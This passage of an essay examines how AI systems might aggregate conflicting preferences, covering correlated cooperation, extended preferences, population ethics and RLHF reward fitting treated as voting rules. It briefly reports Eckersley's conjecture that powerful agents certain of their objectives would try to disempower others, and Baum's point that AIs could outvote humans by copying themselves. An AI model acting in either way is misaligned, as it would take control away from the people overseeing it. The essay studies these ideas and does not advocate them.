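Choosers may also cooperate without a veil or an enforcer if their decisions are correlated. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people who think alike each receive a letter. Without communicating, each person must either give each of the others $2 or take $5. Taking the $5 earns a person more whatever the others do. But if everyone reasons the same way, they either all take it and get $5 each, or all give and get $38 each. Oesterheld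 argues that they should give, because each person's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. Someone who considers only what a choice causes would reject this argument.

The cluster is harder because A, B and C have different options and interests, so it is less clear what one agent's choice reveals about the others'. Oesterheld proposes that such agents all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, and argues against each agent giving its own utility extra weight. For example, two agents in similar positions may each sometimes have to choose between taking an amount for themselves and giving the other slightly more. If both favour themselves even a little, they will sometimes take the smaller amount, and both will end up with less over time.

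The agents still need to choose which impartial weights to use. Oesterheld considers equal weights, which would select P on the cluster, but he objects that the result depends on the arbitrary unit used for each agent's utility. He prefers weights that give every agent the same expected gain from the compromise. If we measure gains relative to an idle cluster, only R gives equal gains, and R has the highest weighted sum only when C's weight is more than six times A's and B's. Oesterheld acknowledges that equal gains also require a common scale. He argues that a mistake about the scale does less harm here, because it changes how the agents share the gains but still leaves each of them with some.

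Weights that make everyone better off don't always exist. In one of his examples, three players with different tastes own various amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake. Unless there is an exact tie, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the vanilla to one player and all the strawberry to one player, so at least one of the three gets nothing.

Another of Oesterheld's examples concerns enforcement. Two agents will each control a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, but they don't yet know which. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can keep one unit of cake or give the other 1.2 units. If the flavours are equally likely and a unit of the less preferred flavour is worth 1, each agent expects 1.5 if both keep their cake and 1.8 if both give it away. If all the cake goes to whoever prefers its flavour, each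 expects 2.2.

Both agents therefore want to agree on that plan beforehand. But if the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing, when it could have had 1 by keeping its own cake. Oesterheld recommends that agents commit in advance to what he calls updatelessness, which means sticking to the plan that was best before they learned the flavour. An updateless agent that became C under P would not ask for a new draw, so it would not need Binmore's enforcer. For this to work, the agents must not only reason alike but also keep acting as though they were still behind the veil.

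### Negotiated norms instead of aggregated preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, want to move away from aggregation altogether. They argue that people's combined stated preferences may not reflect their welfare or what they would accept as legitimate, and that maximising those preferences is computationally intractable and gives people reasons to misreport them. They propose that each AI system instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a relevant stake negotiate and agree on those standards. Different systems could then follow different standards, so society wouldn't need a single objective for all of them.

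This leaves fewer disagreements to resolve. If A, B and C worked on separate machines, their owners could agree on different norms for each agent and would not have to rank P, Q and R. People may also find it easier to agree on a specific norm than on how much everyone's preferences should count. For example, the owners might all accept that no agent should get less than it needs for its essential jobs.

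But the agents share one cluster, which can run only one policy at a time. To negotiate over the cluster, the owners have to settle who counts as a stakeholder, what happens if the talks fail and whether a majority can overrule a minority. The choosers behind the veil faced the same questions, and calling the result a norm doesn't answer them. If the owners agree only that every agent must get at least 3, they rule out P but still need a way to choose between Q and R.

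## Choosing the objectives themselves: impersonal goals, copies and new agents

The veil of ignorance works by hiding positions from choosers whom Rawls describes as "concerned to further their own interests". But an AI agent may want the world to turn out a certain way without wanting anything for itself.

### Goals that don't depend on position

Suppose the utilities in the cluster table measure results for the whole cluster. A's objective is the number of proofs that anyone finishes, B's is the number of weather forecasts and C's is the amount of energy saved. Policy P then yields 12 proofs, 9 forecasts and 1 unit of saved energy. If A doesn't know whose share of the processors it will control, it still prefers P, because P yields 12 proofs whoever controls what. Similarly, B still prefers P and C still prefers R. Their attitudes to risk make no difference, because each policy is worth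 the same to an agent in every position. For A, the average and the minimum value of P across positions are both 12.

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) represent preferences about who to be as rankings of centred worlds, which are pairs of a possible world and an individual in it. A selfish agent can prefer being one individual to being another in the same world. An agent with an impersonal goal is indifferent between the two, because the world is the same in both. If it ranks all pairs by the world alone, hiding its position from it can't change its choice.

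Such an agent might still want a good position as a means to its goal. If A could use whatever processors it received to write more proofs, it would want a large share. Even C would want a large share, so that it could switch the processors off. Rawls's primary goods rest on a similar idea, which he develops in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982). But the table already includes the effects of how the agents use their processors, so A has no further reason to care about its position.

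To make these agents impartial, we would have to hide their objectives too. The chooser would then have to compare being an agent that wants proofs and gets 12 with being one that wants to save energy and saves 5 units. It can't use its own objective to compare them, because it doesn't know what that objective is.

### Does everyone share the same extended preferences?

Extended preferences are preferences between combinations of a person's circumstances and characteristics, including what that person wants. Greaves and Lederman think they make sense. John can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus even though he can't become either, just as someone with an incurable illness can prefer to be well. But for different choosers behind the veil to reach the same answer, they must have the same extended preferences.

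Harsanyi thought that the psychological laws he used to compare people's utilities also show that everyone ranks whole lives the same way. Broome (1993) sets out the argument in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. Let φ stand for everything that causes a person's preferences, such as upbringing and occupation. A single function U(x; φ) can then represent everyone's preferences over x, since two people with the same φ would want the same things. If x also includes those causes, the function seems to give everyone the same ranking of whole lives.

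Broome objects that the function contains many rankings, one for each value of φ, and doesn't compare them. He imagines someone who cares more about comfort and less about excitement as they get older. At age t, the person's utility is (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e, where c is comfort and e is excitement. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, this gives 3.77 at age 20 and 3.89 at age 50. This doesn't show that the person would rather be 50, because dividing the function by t/100 leaves the preferences at each age unchanged but changes the utilities to 18.85 at age 20 and 7.78 at age 50. We would make the same mistake if we compared the rewards of two AI agents to decide which objective is better to have.

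People's extended preferences also seem to differ. Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's characteristics, than a financial adviser with an adviser's characteristics, and he expects an adviser to prefer the opposite. He knows he would value knowledge less if he were an adviser, but he values it highly now. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed removing such differences by including their causes among the things people choose between. Broome replies that contemplating a different set of values doesn't free us from our own.

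Another argument for shared extended preferences is that nothing of your own personality would remain if you took on all of someone else's characteristics. Their life would therefore be exactly as good for you, or for anyone else who took their place, as it is for them. Well-informed choosers who prefer whatever is better for them should then rank lives the same way. Broome accepts that the life would be equally good for anyone, but he doubts that we can always say which of two lives is better. If we can't, an academic and an adviser could rank their lives differently without either being irrational or misinformed. Arrow, whom Broome counts among the supporters of shared extended preferences, suggests in a discussion of Rawls that people with different life experiences may never be able to have the same information.

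If extended preferences differ, someone needs a rule for combining them, which the veil was supposed to make unnecessary. Greaves and Lederman show in their companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), that combining them leads to a problem related to Arrow's theorem, and they recommend rules that violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Broome is sure that we can compare people's well-being, but he thinks the comparisons need a basis other than preferences. In a forum comment on Harsanyi's theorem, Nebel describes one basis that Broome has proposed. On this view, judging whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another is itself a way of comparing the two benefits. A designer could compare A's and C's gains this way, but couldn't then use the comparison to justify a judgment about their relative importance, because the comparison already depends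 on that judgment.

Rawls objected to shared extended preferences on moral grounds. He thought free and rational people could hold many conflicting ideas of a good life. If they all ranked whole lives on one scale, they would have to be willing to give up their convictions and loyalties whenever a different set promised more satisfaction. In his 1982 essay he called such people "bare persons". An untrained AI model has no preferences to choose with until developers train it, though it may seem closer to a bare person than any human is, because they can train it to pursue many different objectives.

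### Objectives that are easy to satisfy

A designer who can choose reward functions may be tempted to choose ones that are easy to satisfy. Suppose agents rewarded for writing hard proofs get 60 per cent of their maximum reward, while agents rewarded for idling get 100 per cent. With three proof-writing agents, average satisfaction is 60 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if the designer retrains one agent to idle, 87 per cent with two and 100 per cent with all three, but then no agent writes proofs.

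Greaves and Lederman criticise the percentage of satisfied desires as a measure of human well-being because it ignores how strong the desires are. By this measure, getting a bicycle but not a good job is as good as getting the job but not the bicycle. Weighting desires by their strength would solve this problem, but not the problem of retraining, which replaces the desires themselves.

Broome shows why with a model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari. In a simplified version, drinking w₁ units of whisky today makes whisky more attractive relative to bread tomorrow. The utility function w₁w₂ + b₂ represents tomorrow's preferences, where w₂ and b₂ are tomorrow's whisky and bread. If w₂ is 2 and b₂ is 4, doubling w₁ from 1 to 2 raises this utility from 6 to 8. But w₂ + b₂/w₁ represents the same preferences, and the same change lowers that utility from 6 to 4. Comparing utilities before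 and after the change therefore can't establish whether becoming addicted is good for the drinker, or whether retraining is good for an agent.

One solution is to give success at proofs more weight than success at idling. The proof-writing agents rank higher if their satisfaction counts more than 5/3 times as much as the idle agents'. This avoids the absurd result, but only because the designer has decided that proofs are worth more. The designer could more simply state that judgment directly, without appealing to the agents' satisfaction.

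The designer could instead judge changes by the objectives that agents already have. The proof-writing agents' objective would then count against retraining them, because retraining would lead to fewer proofs. But the idle agents' objective would also count against retraining them to write proofs, so this approach favours whichever objectives happened to come first. It also gives the designer no guidance before any agents exist.

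Rawls's approach would compare agents' primary goods, the things they have to work with, instead of how satisfied they are. One advantage is that anyone can check who has these goods without examining people's psychology. If processors play that role on the cluster, an idle agent with four processors is as well off as a proof-writing agent with four, and making agents easy to satisfy gains nothing. However, allocating processors by this measure would give them to agents that have no use for them, and the measure can't be used to decide which kind of agent to build. Rawls intended primary goods for questions about the basic institutions shared by people who already have their own aims.

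### Ten copies of one agent

Software is easy to copy, so C's owner could run ten copies of C. Suppose each copy gets the same utility that C would have got alone, and return to the original interpretation of the table, in which each agent cares about its own jobs. The sums become 31 for P, 56 for Q and 60 for R, exactly as if we had multiplied C's utilities by ten. The other rules treat copying and rescaling differently:

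| Rule | One C | C's utilities multiplied by 10 | Ten copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | P | R | R |
| Nash product | Q | Q | R |
| Minimum | R | P | R |

Changing C's unit of utility doesn't affect how the Nash product ranks the policies, but copying C can. Each extra copy multiplies the product by 5 under R and by only 4 under Q, so R overtakes Q once there are five copies. Copies don't affect the minimum rule's choice because they don't change the lowest utility under any policy. Behind the veil, a chooser with an equal chance of being each agent now has a 10/12 chance of being a copy of C, so it picks R if it maximises expected utility.

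Whether ten copies of an agent should count for more than one depends on what their utilities represent. If each copy has its own jobs and its own interest in finishing them, ten copies may have a stronger claim than one. If all ten just want the cluster to save energy, adding their utilities counts the same savings ten times.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AIs with votes could outvote humans by copying themselves. He says it would arguably be unjust to deny them votes just because they would win, and compares doing so to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority.

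We could divide C's original weight among its copies. The sum rule would then pick P again, and C's owner would gain nothing by copying it. But each copy would count for only a tenth as much as A, even if it had its own work and its interests later changed. If we instead counted each distinct objective once, two owners who independently trained agents for the same task would have to share one vote, and someone could gain an extra vote by slightly changing a copy's reward function.

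### How many agents should exist?

Total and average utility can rank options differently when the designer also chooses how many agents to create. For example, 1,000 agents with a utility of 0.2 each have a higher total than 10 agents with a utility of 10 each (200 compared with 100), but a much lower average. Choosing the larger group is an example of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one.

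The average rule avoids this, but it can rank adding a miserable agent above adding agents with positive welfare. Suppose we start with the 10 agents and can add either one agent at −10 or 20 agents at 7. The average is about 8.2 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the rule ranks the first higher. Population ethicists call this the Sadistic Conclusion.

The total rule now depends on the zero point, because 0 has to mean that existing is no better or worse for the agent than not existing. We can't tell from an AI agent's behaviour which level of reward, if any, is as good as not existing. Subtracting 0.15 from every agent's utility changes the totals for the original two groups to 98.5 and 50, which reverses their order. An equal shift doesn't change the ranking under the average rule.

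The veil leads to the average rule if the chooser is certain to exist and equally likely to be any member of the group. If the chooser might instead be any of 1,000 possible agents, and not existing counts as 0, the chooser's expected utility is 0.1 with the smaller group and 0.2 with the larger, so the chooser prefers the group with the higher total utility. The theorist therefore has to decide whether agents who may never exist belong behind the veil.

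Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that these problems can't be solved by finding a better formula. He points out that AI systems might escape Arrow's theorem, because its assumption that we can't compare individuals' preferences may not apply to them. But the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved impossibility theorems that apply even when we know everyone's welfare. One involves four conditions:

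- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding lives with positive welfare doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: if we add enough people at a low level to a better-off group, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, at any chosen level between the two.
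- Egalitarian dominance: an equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it has higher welfare.

To see the conflict, suppose the population in the quality condition is 10 people at 100. Raising them to 101 and adding a very large number of people at 1 doesn't make things worse, by dominance addition. Putting everyone at 2 is at least as good, by inequality aversion, and putting everyone at 3 is better still, by egalitarian dominance. The final population is therefore better than the original one. But 3 is very low, so the quality condition implies that the original population is at least as good as the final one.

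Philosophers often respond by giving up one of the conditions. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI system while people disagree about it, and proposes that systems making high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives. One option is to leave some populations unranked. At least two of the four comparisons above must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the other three would determine it.

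Another option is to assign a probability to each comparison. Any complete ranking must violate at least one of the four conditions, so their probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or higher. In general, for a cycle of n + 1 comparisons, at least one condition is violated with probability 1/(n + 1) or higher.

This is more honest than false precision, but the system still has to act. Eckersley suggests asking for human supervision when no option is clearly best. But a human supervisor faces the same four conditions, so asking for help doesn't remove the conflict. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while those with uncertain objectives will do so only if the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

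### Can the AI work out what society wants?

Some proposals for AI ethics have the AI learn its objective from people, so that its designers don't have to choose one. Baum argues that the designers must still first decide whose views count (standing), how the AI finds out what those views are (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation). The AI can't make these decisions by asking everyone, because it would already need to know whom to ask, how to ask them and what to do with conflicting answers. Baum compares this to women's suffrage in the United States, where men voted on whether women could vote.

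Baum's example of an autonomous car shows how much standing can matter. A car that learns from its passengers may drive fast, while people who suffer from its pollution would want it to save energy. Measurement can matter just as much. If a passenger drives fast but says that people should drive slowly to protect the environment, the car would learn different values by watching her than by asking her. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future. The annual discount rates ranged from −6 per cent, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worth nothing.

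Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal to follow people's better-informed wishes, is partly meant to resolve such contradictions. Baum doubts that more reflection always leads to better values. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded through careful reasoning that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Yudkowsky wants people's values to develop through contact with others, because he expects this to make them nicer. Baum replies that groups can also become conformist or favour their own members, and that many distinguished moral philosophers worked largely alone.

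CEV's designers must also decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating the wishes of humankind, which leaves out animals and any technologically enhanced "posthumans" that might exist later. If most people would rather remain as they are, posthumans might exist only if the designers had given them standing in advance. But an AI can't survey or observe beings that don't yet exist, so someone would have to speak for them. The AI would also need to compare how strongly people hold their views. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong preference held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. But some people treat certain values as absolute. The AI would misrepresent these people if it limited the strength of those values, but without a limit it would have no way to settle conflicts between absolute values.

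A defender of CEV could reply that Benatar's view would be only one among billions, and Baum accepts that we don't know whether such cases are outliers. Calling Benatar's conclusion worse also assumes that our current values are the right standard, which CEV leaves open. A defender could also point out that women gained the vote through a process that had excluded them. A flawed starting point can sometimes be corrected from within, but only if those who already have a say choose to extend it to others.

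Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate society's aggregate values to bias an AI. According to a summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, they could do this through any of the three decisions (standing, measurement or aggregation). On the cluster, C's owner could manipulate standing by adding copies of C, or measurement by inflating C's reported utilities.

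Baum concludes that the case for letting an AI learn society's values is weak, and that designers could instead give it a fixed ethical view. But he acknowledges that this wouldn't avoid the hardest decisions. A utilitarian AI would still need to know whether future people and other AIs count, and if AIs do count, enough copies of them could still outweigh everyone else.

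## Learning one reward function from many people's judgments

The decisions Baum describes about standing, measurement and aggregation also arise when developers train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the model's outputs have standing, their judgments are the measurements, and the formula that fits a reward function to those judgments aggregates them. Developers usually pick that formula for statistical reasons, but it also works as a voting rule.

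### From judgments to rewards

The developer gives the model a prompt, collects two responses and asks someone which is better. After many people have done this for many prompts, the developer pools their answers without telling the reward model who gave which. The reward model then learns a score r for each response. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response a to response b with probability

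σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option 73% and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising a loss equal to the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by eˢʳ and rescales, where r is the response's score and s is the strength of this training. If one response scores 0.3 higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 1.35 when s is 1 and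 by 4.5 when s is 5. A small difference in how the reward model aggregates judgments can therefore have a large effect on what the language model writes.

When people really disagree, no single set of scores describes them all, and the loss determines the compromise.

### Why the standard fit is a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the compromise is a Borda count if data is unlimited, people compare every pair of responses equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the result to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

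When the loss is as low as possible, a slight change to a's score can't reduce it, so the slope of the loss with respect to r(a) is zero. This gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summed over every other response c

where p(a, c) is the share of people who prefer a to c. The left side is the total of a's predicted win rates and the right side is the total of its observed ones. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher observed total. A response earns one Borda point each time someone ranks it above another response, so the observed total is its Borda count divided by the number of people.

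Suppose three people rank three responses x, y, z and two people rank them y, z, x. The Borda count gives y 7 points, x 6 and z 2. If we set z's score to 0, the standard fit gives x about 1.24 and y about 1.55.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first response | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 60% | 42% |
| x over z | 60% | 78% |
| y over z | 100% | 82% |

Most of the five people prefer x to y, but the fitted reward function scores y above x. This happens because all five prefer y to z, and raising y's score to reflect that pushes it above x's. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a response that many people find acceptable, and they report the common criticism that choosing it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

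The result also depends on which responses the developer samples. In the example, y wins only if z makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so a few extra versions of z, which nobody ranks first, can make y overtake x. The Borda count fails independence in the same way, as we saw earlier, but here nobody has to propose the extra options deliberately. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025 that developers can reduce the problem by reweighting the comparisons.

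Many developers also replace people's answers about each pair with the majority's answer before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted model then ranks options by the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each option wins. In the example, x wins two contests, y wins one and z wins none, so a step that looks like data cleaning changes the winner from y to x.

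### What the fit loses

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's rankings. The count reflects how many responses people would rank below that one, but not how much worse those responses are. In their example, most students using a chatbot for university admissions advice have high incomes and slightly prefer responses that don't mention Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The fitted reward function therefore gives information about the grants a lower score, even if poorer students would gain far more from it than the others would lose.

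The standard fit ranks responses by average utility in the special case where individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only anonymous comparisons can always recover that ranking, because the comparisons are the same whether the minority has a little or a great deal at stake.

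Their own method estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which half of the judgments concern which response is more helpful and half which is more harmless. The reward model's input doesn't include which question the person was answering. When they trained a standard reward model on the whole dataset, it scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. Training on the harmlessness judgments alone reduced the figure to 3.7%, but the resulting model was no better than chance at recognising helpful responses.

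With average scores, one version of the new method did worse than the standard model, at 32.1%. Scoring each response at the 1st percentile, near the bottom of its range, lowered the figure to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. This scoring resembles maximin because a response has to do reasonably well by both standards. But the experiment combined two sets of instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about how the method would treat two groups of people with different values.

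### Rewards that must generalise

A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has judged, so it calculates scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear reward, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. It considers two axioms, the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency. If some linear reward can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the second axiom requires the rule to choose that ranking.

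The Borda count always satisfies the Pareto condition, but Ge and colleagues prove that linear rewards fitted with the standard loss, or with a wide range of other convex losses, can violate both axioms. In their counterexample, more than half of the people submit the same ranking of six responses and everyone prefers one response to another, yet the fitted reward ranks the second above the first. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but say that the theorem holds once the value is corrected.

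Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure using an example with one judge. Each response has two features, and the judge gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. Responses a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01) are then worth 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so the judge ranks them a, c, b. The squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which is far ahead on the first feature, so the fitted model gives that feature almost all the weight. This makes c's score about −0.01 and puts it below b, though the judge prefers c. With several judges, disagreement can have the same effect as the limit on the weights, because larger weights increase the loss on judgments that go the other way.

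The Pareto condition can still fail with a more complex reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one, if their parameters are suitably bounded. But they choose the responses after fixing the model's size, and a sufficiently large model could give those responses any combination of scores. So we can't infer from these theorems how often the much larger reward models that developers use reverse a unanimous judgment.

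Changing the data can help. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the standard fit satisfies the Pareto condition if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison are equally far apart. Covering the directions evenly isn't enough without equal distances. The fit can violate pairwise majority consistency even when both conditions hold, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this axiom is always desirable. If 51% of people want one direction and 49% want another, the axiom requires the rule to follow the larger group completely, and to switch completely if a few people change sides.

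Ge and colleagues instead adapt the Copeland rule. Their procedure considers only linear rewards that respect every unanimous preference. It looks at the responses that such a reward could rank first and puts the one with the most majority wins in first place, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The requirement to respect unanimity must be explicit, because they prove that no linear rule based only on which side wins each majority contest can satisfy the Pareto condition. The procedure satisfies both axioms, but it requires that the features can represent every person's ranking.

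Nasipuri and colleagues drop that requirement by adding a correction to each response's linear score. Suppose three responses have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear reward can only rank them in ascending or descending order. If the feature's weight is 1, the middle response needs a correction of just over 1 to rank first. The method minimizes the total correction needed to satisfy the axioms, leaving out some majority preferences where they form a cycle. Developers can't use the corrections for new responses, so a second version also tries to reduce the number of violations when responses are scored without them. On a dataset that recorded each person's judgments, this version had 16.12% fewer violations than the standard linear fit.

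Better features can't make the Bradley–Terry model fit win rates that form a cycle. In the earlier cycle over processors, each majority was two thirds of the agents. For the model to predict a win rate of two thirds, the winner's lead must be log 2, or about 0.69. The leads of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X would then add up to about 2.08, but leads around a cycle always add up to 0.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same win rates to illustrate a more general result. They divide a reward model's avoidable loss into an embedding loss, which arises when the model's features fail to distinguish responses, and an agreement cost, which arises when no scores can reproduce the win rates. If the features treat X and Z as the same response, that response has an average win rate of 1/2 against Y, so the cycle disappears and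 all of the loss is embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, the total loss is the same, but all of it is agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues argue that a reward model may do best with an intermediate number of features, and in their experiments total loss was often lowest there. However, adding features should not raise a model's lowest possible loss unless something restricts how the model turns features into scores, because the scores need not depend on the extra features. The result may therefore help with training a particular model, but it doesn't show that distinguishing more responses makes people's preferences harder to aggregate.

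### Can a different loss implement a different voting rule?

In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) want developers to choose the voting rule openly, by choosing the loss. They propose one loss for the Copeland rule and another for the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. In the five-person example, the ranking x, y, z contradicts four judgments and y, x, z contradicts five, so the Kemeny rule ranks x first.

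An and colleagues' Copeland loss gives little extra credit for increasing a lead that is already clear. They prove that for any single pair, minimizing this loss puts the majority's choice first. But they also note that the standard loss does the same for a single pair, and it still leads to the Borda count when there are many responses. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the new loss implements the Copeland rule. If its penalty for large leads is very small, each contradicted judgment adds almost the same amount to the loss, so the best ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest judgments. This is the Kemeny rule, which can differ from Copeland's when majority preferences form cycles.

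El Gadarri, Aouad and Farias (2025) use a similar idea in *The Sign Estimator*, but to recover the ranking by average utility. They replace the standard loss with one that depends only on whether the reward model scores the person's chosen response higher than the other. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, most people prefer the response with the higher average utility, so a model that matches majority preferences ranks the responses correctly. The Pell Grant example is not symmetric in this way, because a small group has much more at stake than everyone else.

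### What else could training maximise?

Other methods change the language model's training objective. The table applies them to policies P, Q and R, treating A, B and C as three people with the utilities from the running example.

| Method | What it maximises | Information it needs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | Average win rate | Pooled comparisons | P |
| Sign estimator | Agreement with pairwise choices | Pooled comparisons | P |
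| Maximal lottery | Lowest win rate against any rival | Pooled comparisons | P |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Lowest reward of any group | Comparable reward levels for each group | R |
| Nash welfare | Product of the parties' gains | Each party's rewards and baseline | Q |
| Policy aggregation (lowest percentile) | Lowest percentile in anyone's ranking of policies | Each person's rewards, in any unit | 13% P, 87% Q |

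Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. It learns a separate reward function for each group of people with similar preferences, then trains the language model to raise the lowest group's expected reward. This protects minorities whose preferences would get little weight if one reward function were fit to everyone's judgments. But it requires comparing reward levels between groups, and people's choices between responses aren't enough to establish that comparison.

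In *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, Zhong and colleagues (2024) learn a reward function for each party and combine them in several ways, including Nash welfare, which multiplies the parties' gains over a baseline. They prove bounds on how much data this requires. For a chatbot, the baseline could be the original model's behaviour or a refusal to answer, and the choice can change which response scores highest.

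**Maximal lotteries.** A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing among the options such that no rival beats it more than half the time. Peter Fishburn studied the rule in 1984, and Hollender and Kraiczy note that a newer training method, Nash learning from human feedback, leads to the same solution. That method compares whole policies by their win rates, without fitting a score to each response. In the cycle over processors, the maximal lottery chooses X, Y and Z with probability 1/3 each. When one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery chooses it with certainty, so it picks x in the five-person example and P on the cluster. The rule handles cycles well, but it gives C no more protection than majority voting does.

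**Policy aggregation.** In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) score a policy for each person by the percentage of all possible policies that the person likes less. Changing the unit or zero of someone's rewards leaves these percentiles unchanged, so there is no need to compare reward scales. Suppose the possible policies are all the lotteries over P, Q and R. Every agent prefers a lottery with a 13% chance of P and an 87% chance of Q to at least 57% of them, and no other lottery has a higher minimum percentile across the agents. A theorem in geometry by Branko Grünbaum guarantees that some policy is at or above everyone's 37th percentile, however many people there are. The method's weakness is that the percentiles depend on which policies count as possible, much as relative utilitarianism depends on its list of options.

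A developer can maximise total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that a single list of the system's average effects on those features then determines everyone's welfare. The developer can therefore solve the problem with linear optimisation, a standard method. On the cluster, guaranteeing everyone an expected utility of 3 leads to choosing P a third of the time and Q otherwise. Raising the guarantee to 4 leads to Q, and raising it to 5 leads to R, the maximin choice. This makes the trade-off between the total and the minimum explicit, but it still depends on a common scale for utility.

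### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare methods by their distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. They measure each person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that people prefer a to b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where a higher β means more consistent choices.

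Suppose β is 10, and 4.5% of people get a utility of 1 from response x and 0 from y. Everyone else gets 0 from x and 0.01 from y. People in the minority almost always choose x, while the others are nearly indifferent and choose y 52.5% of the time. In the pooled data, y wins 50.1% of comparisons, so the standard fit, the sign estimator and the maximal lottery all select y. But the average utility of y is about 0.0096, less than a quarter of the 0.045 for x.

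Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of about β/2 when β is large, and that no method can guarantee less. For RLHF and direct preference optimisation, a popular variant without a separate reward model, the distortion is at least about β. When training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, their distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on how developers sample the pairs.

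These bounds give a strong reason to prefer Nash learning if the aim is to maximise average utility and the assumptions hold. Those assumptions include that everyone's utilities have the same range and that the same β applies to everyone. The bounds don't measure how utility is distributed, so a method can have low distortion and still treat a minority badly.

### Does Arrow's theorem rule out alignment with many people?

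Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, used Arrow's theorem to argue that no single voting protocol can align AI systems with everyone through RLHF. He also used Sen's result that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with letting people decide their own private matters. He concluded that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible because a system aligned with everyone must violate some users' private ethical preferences.

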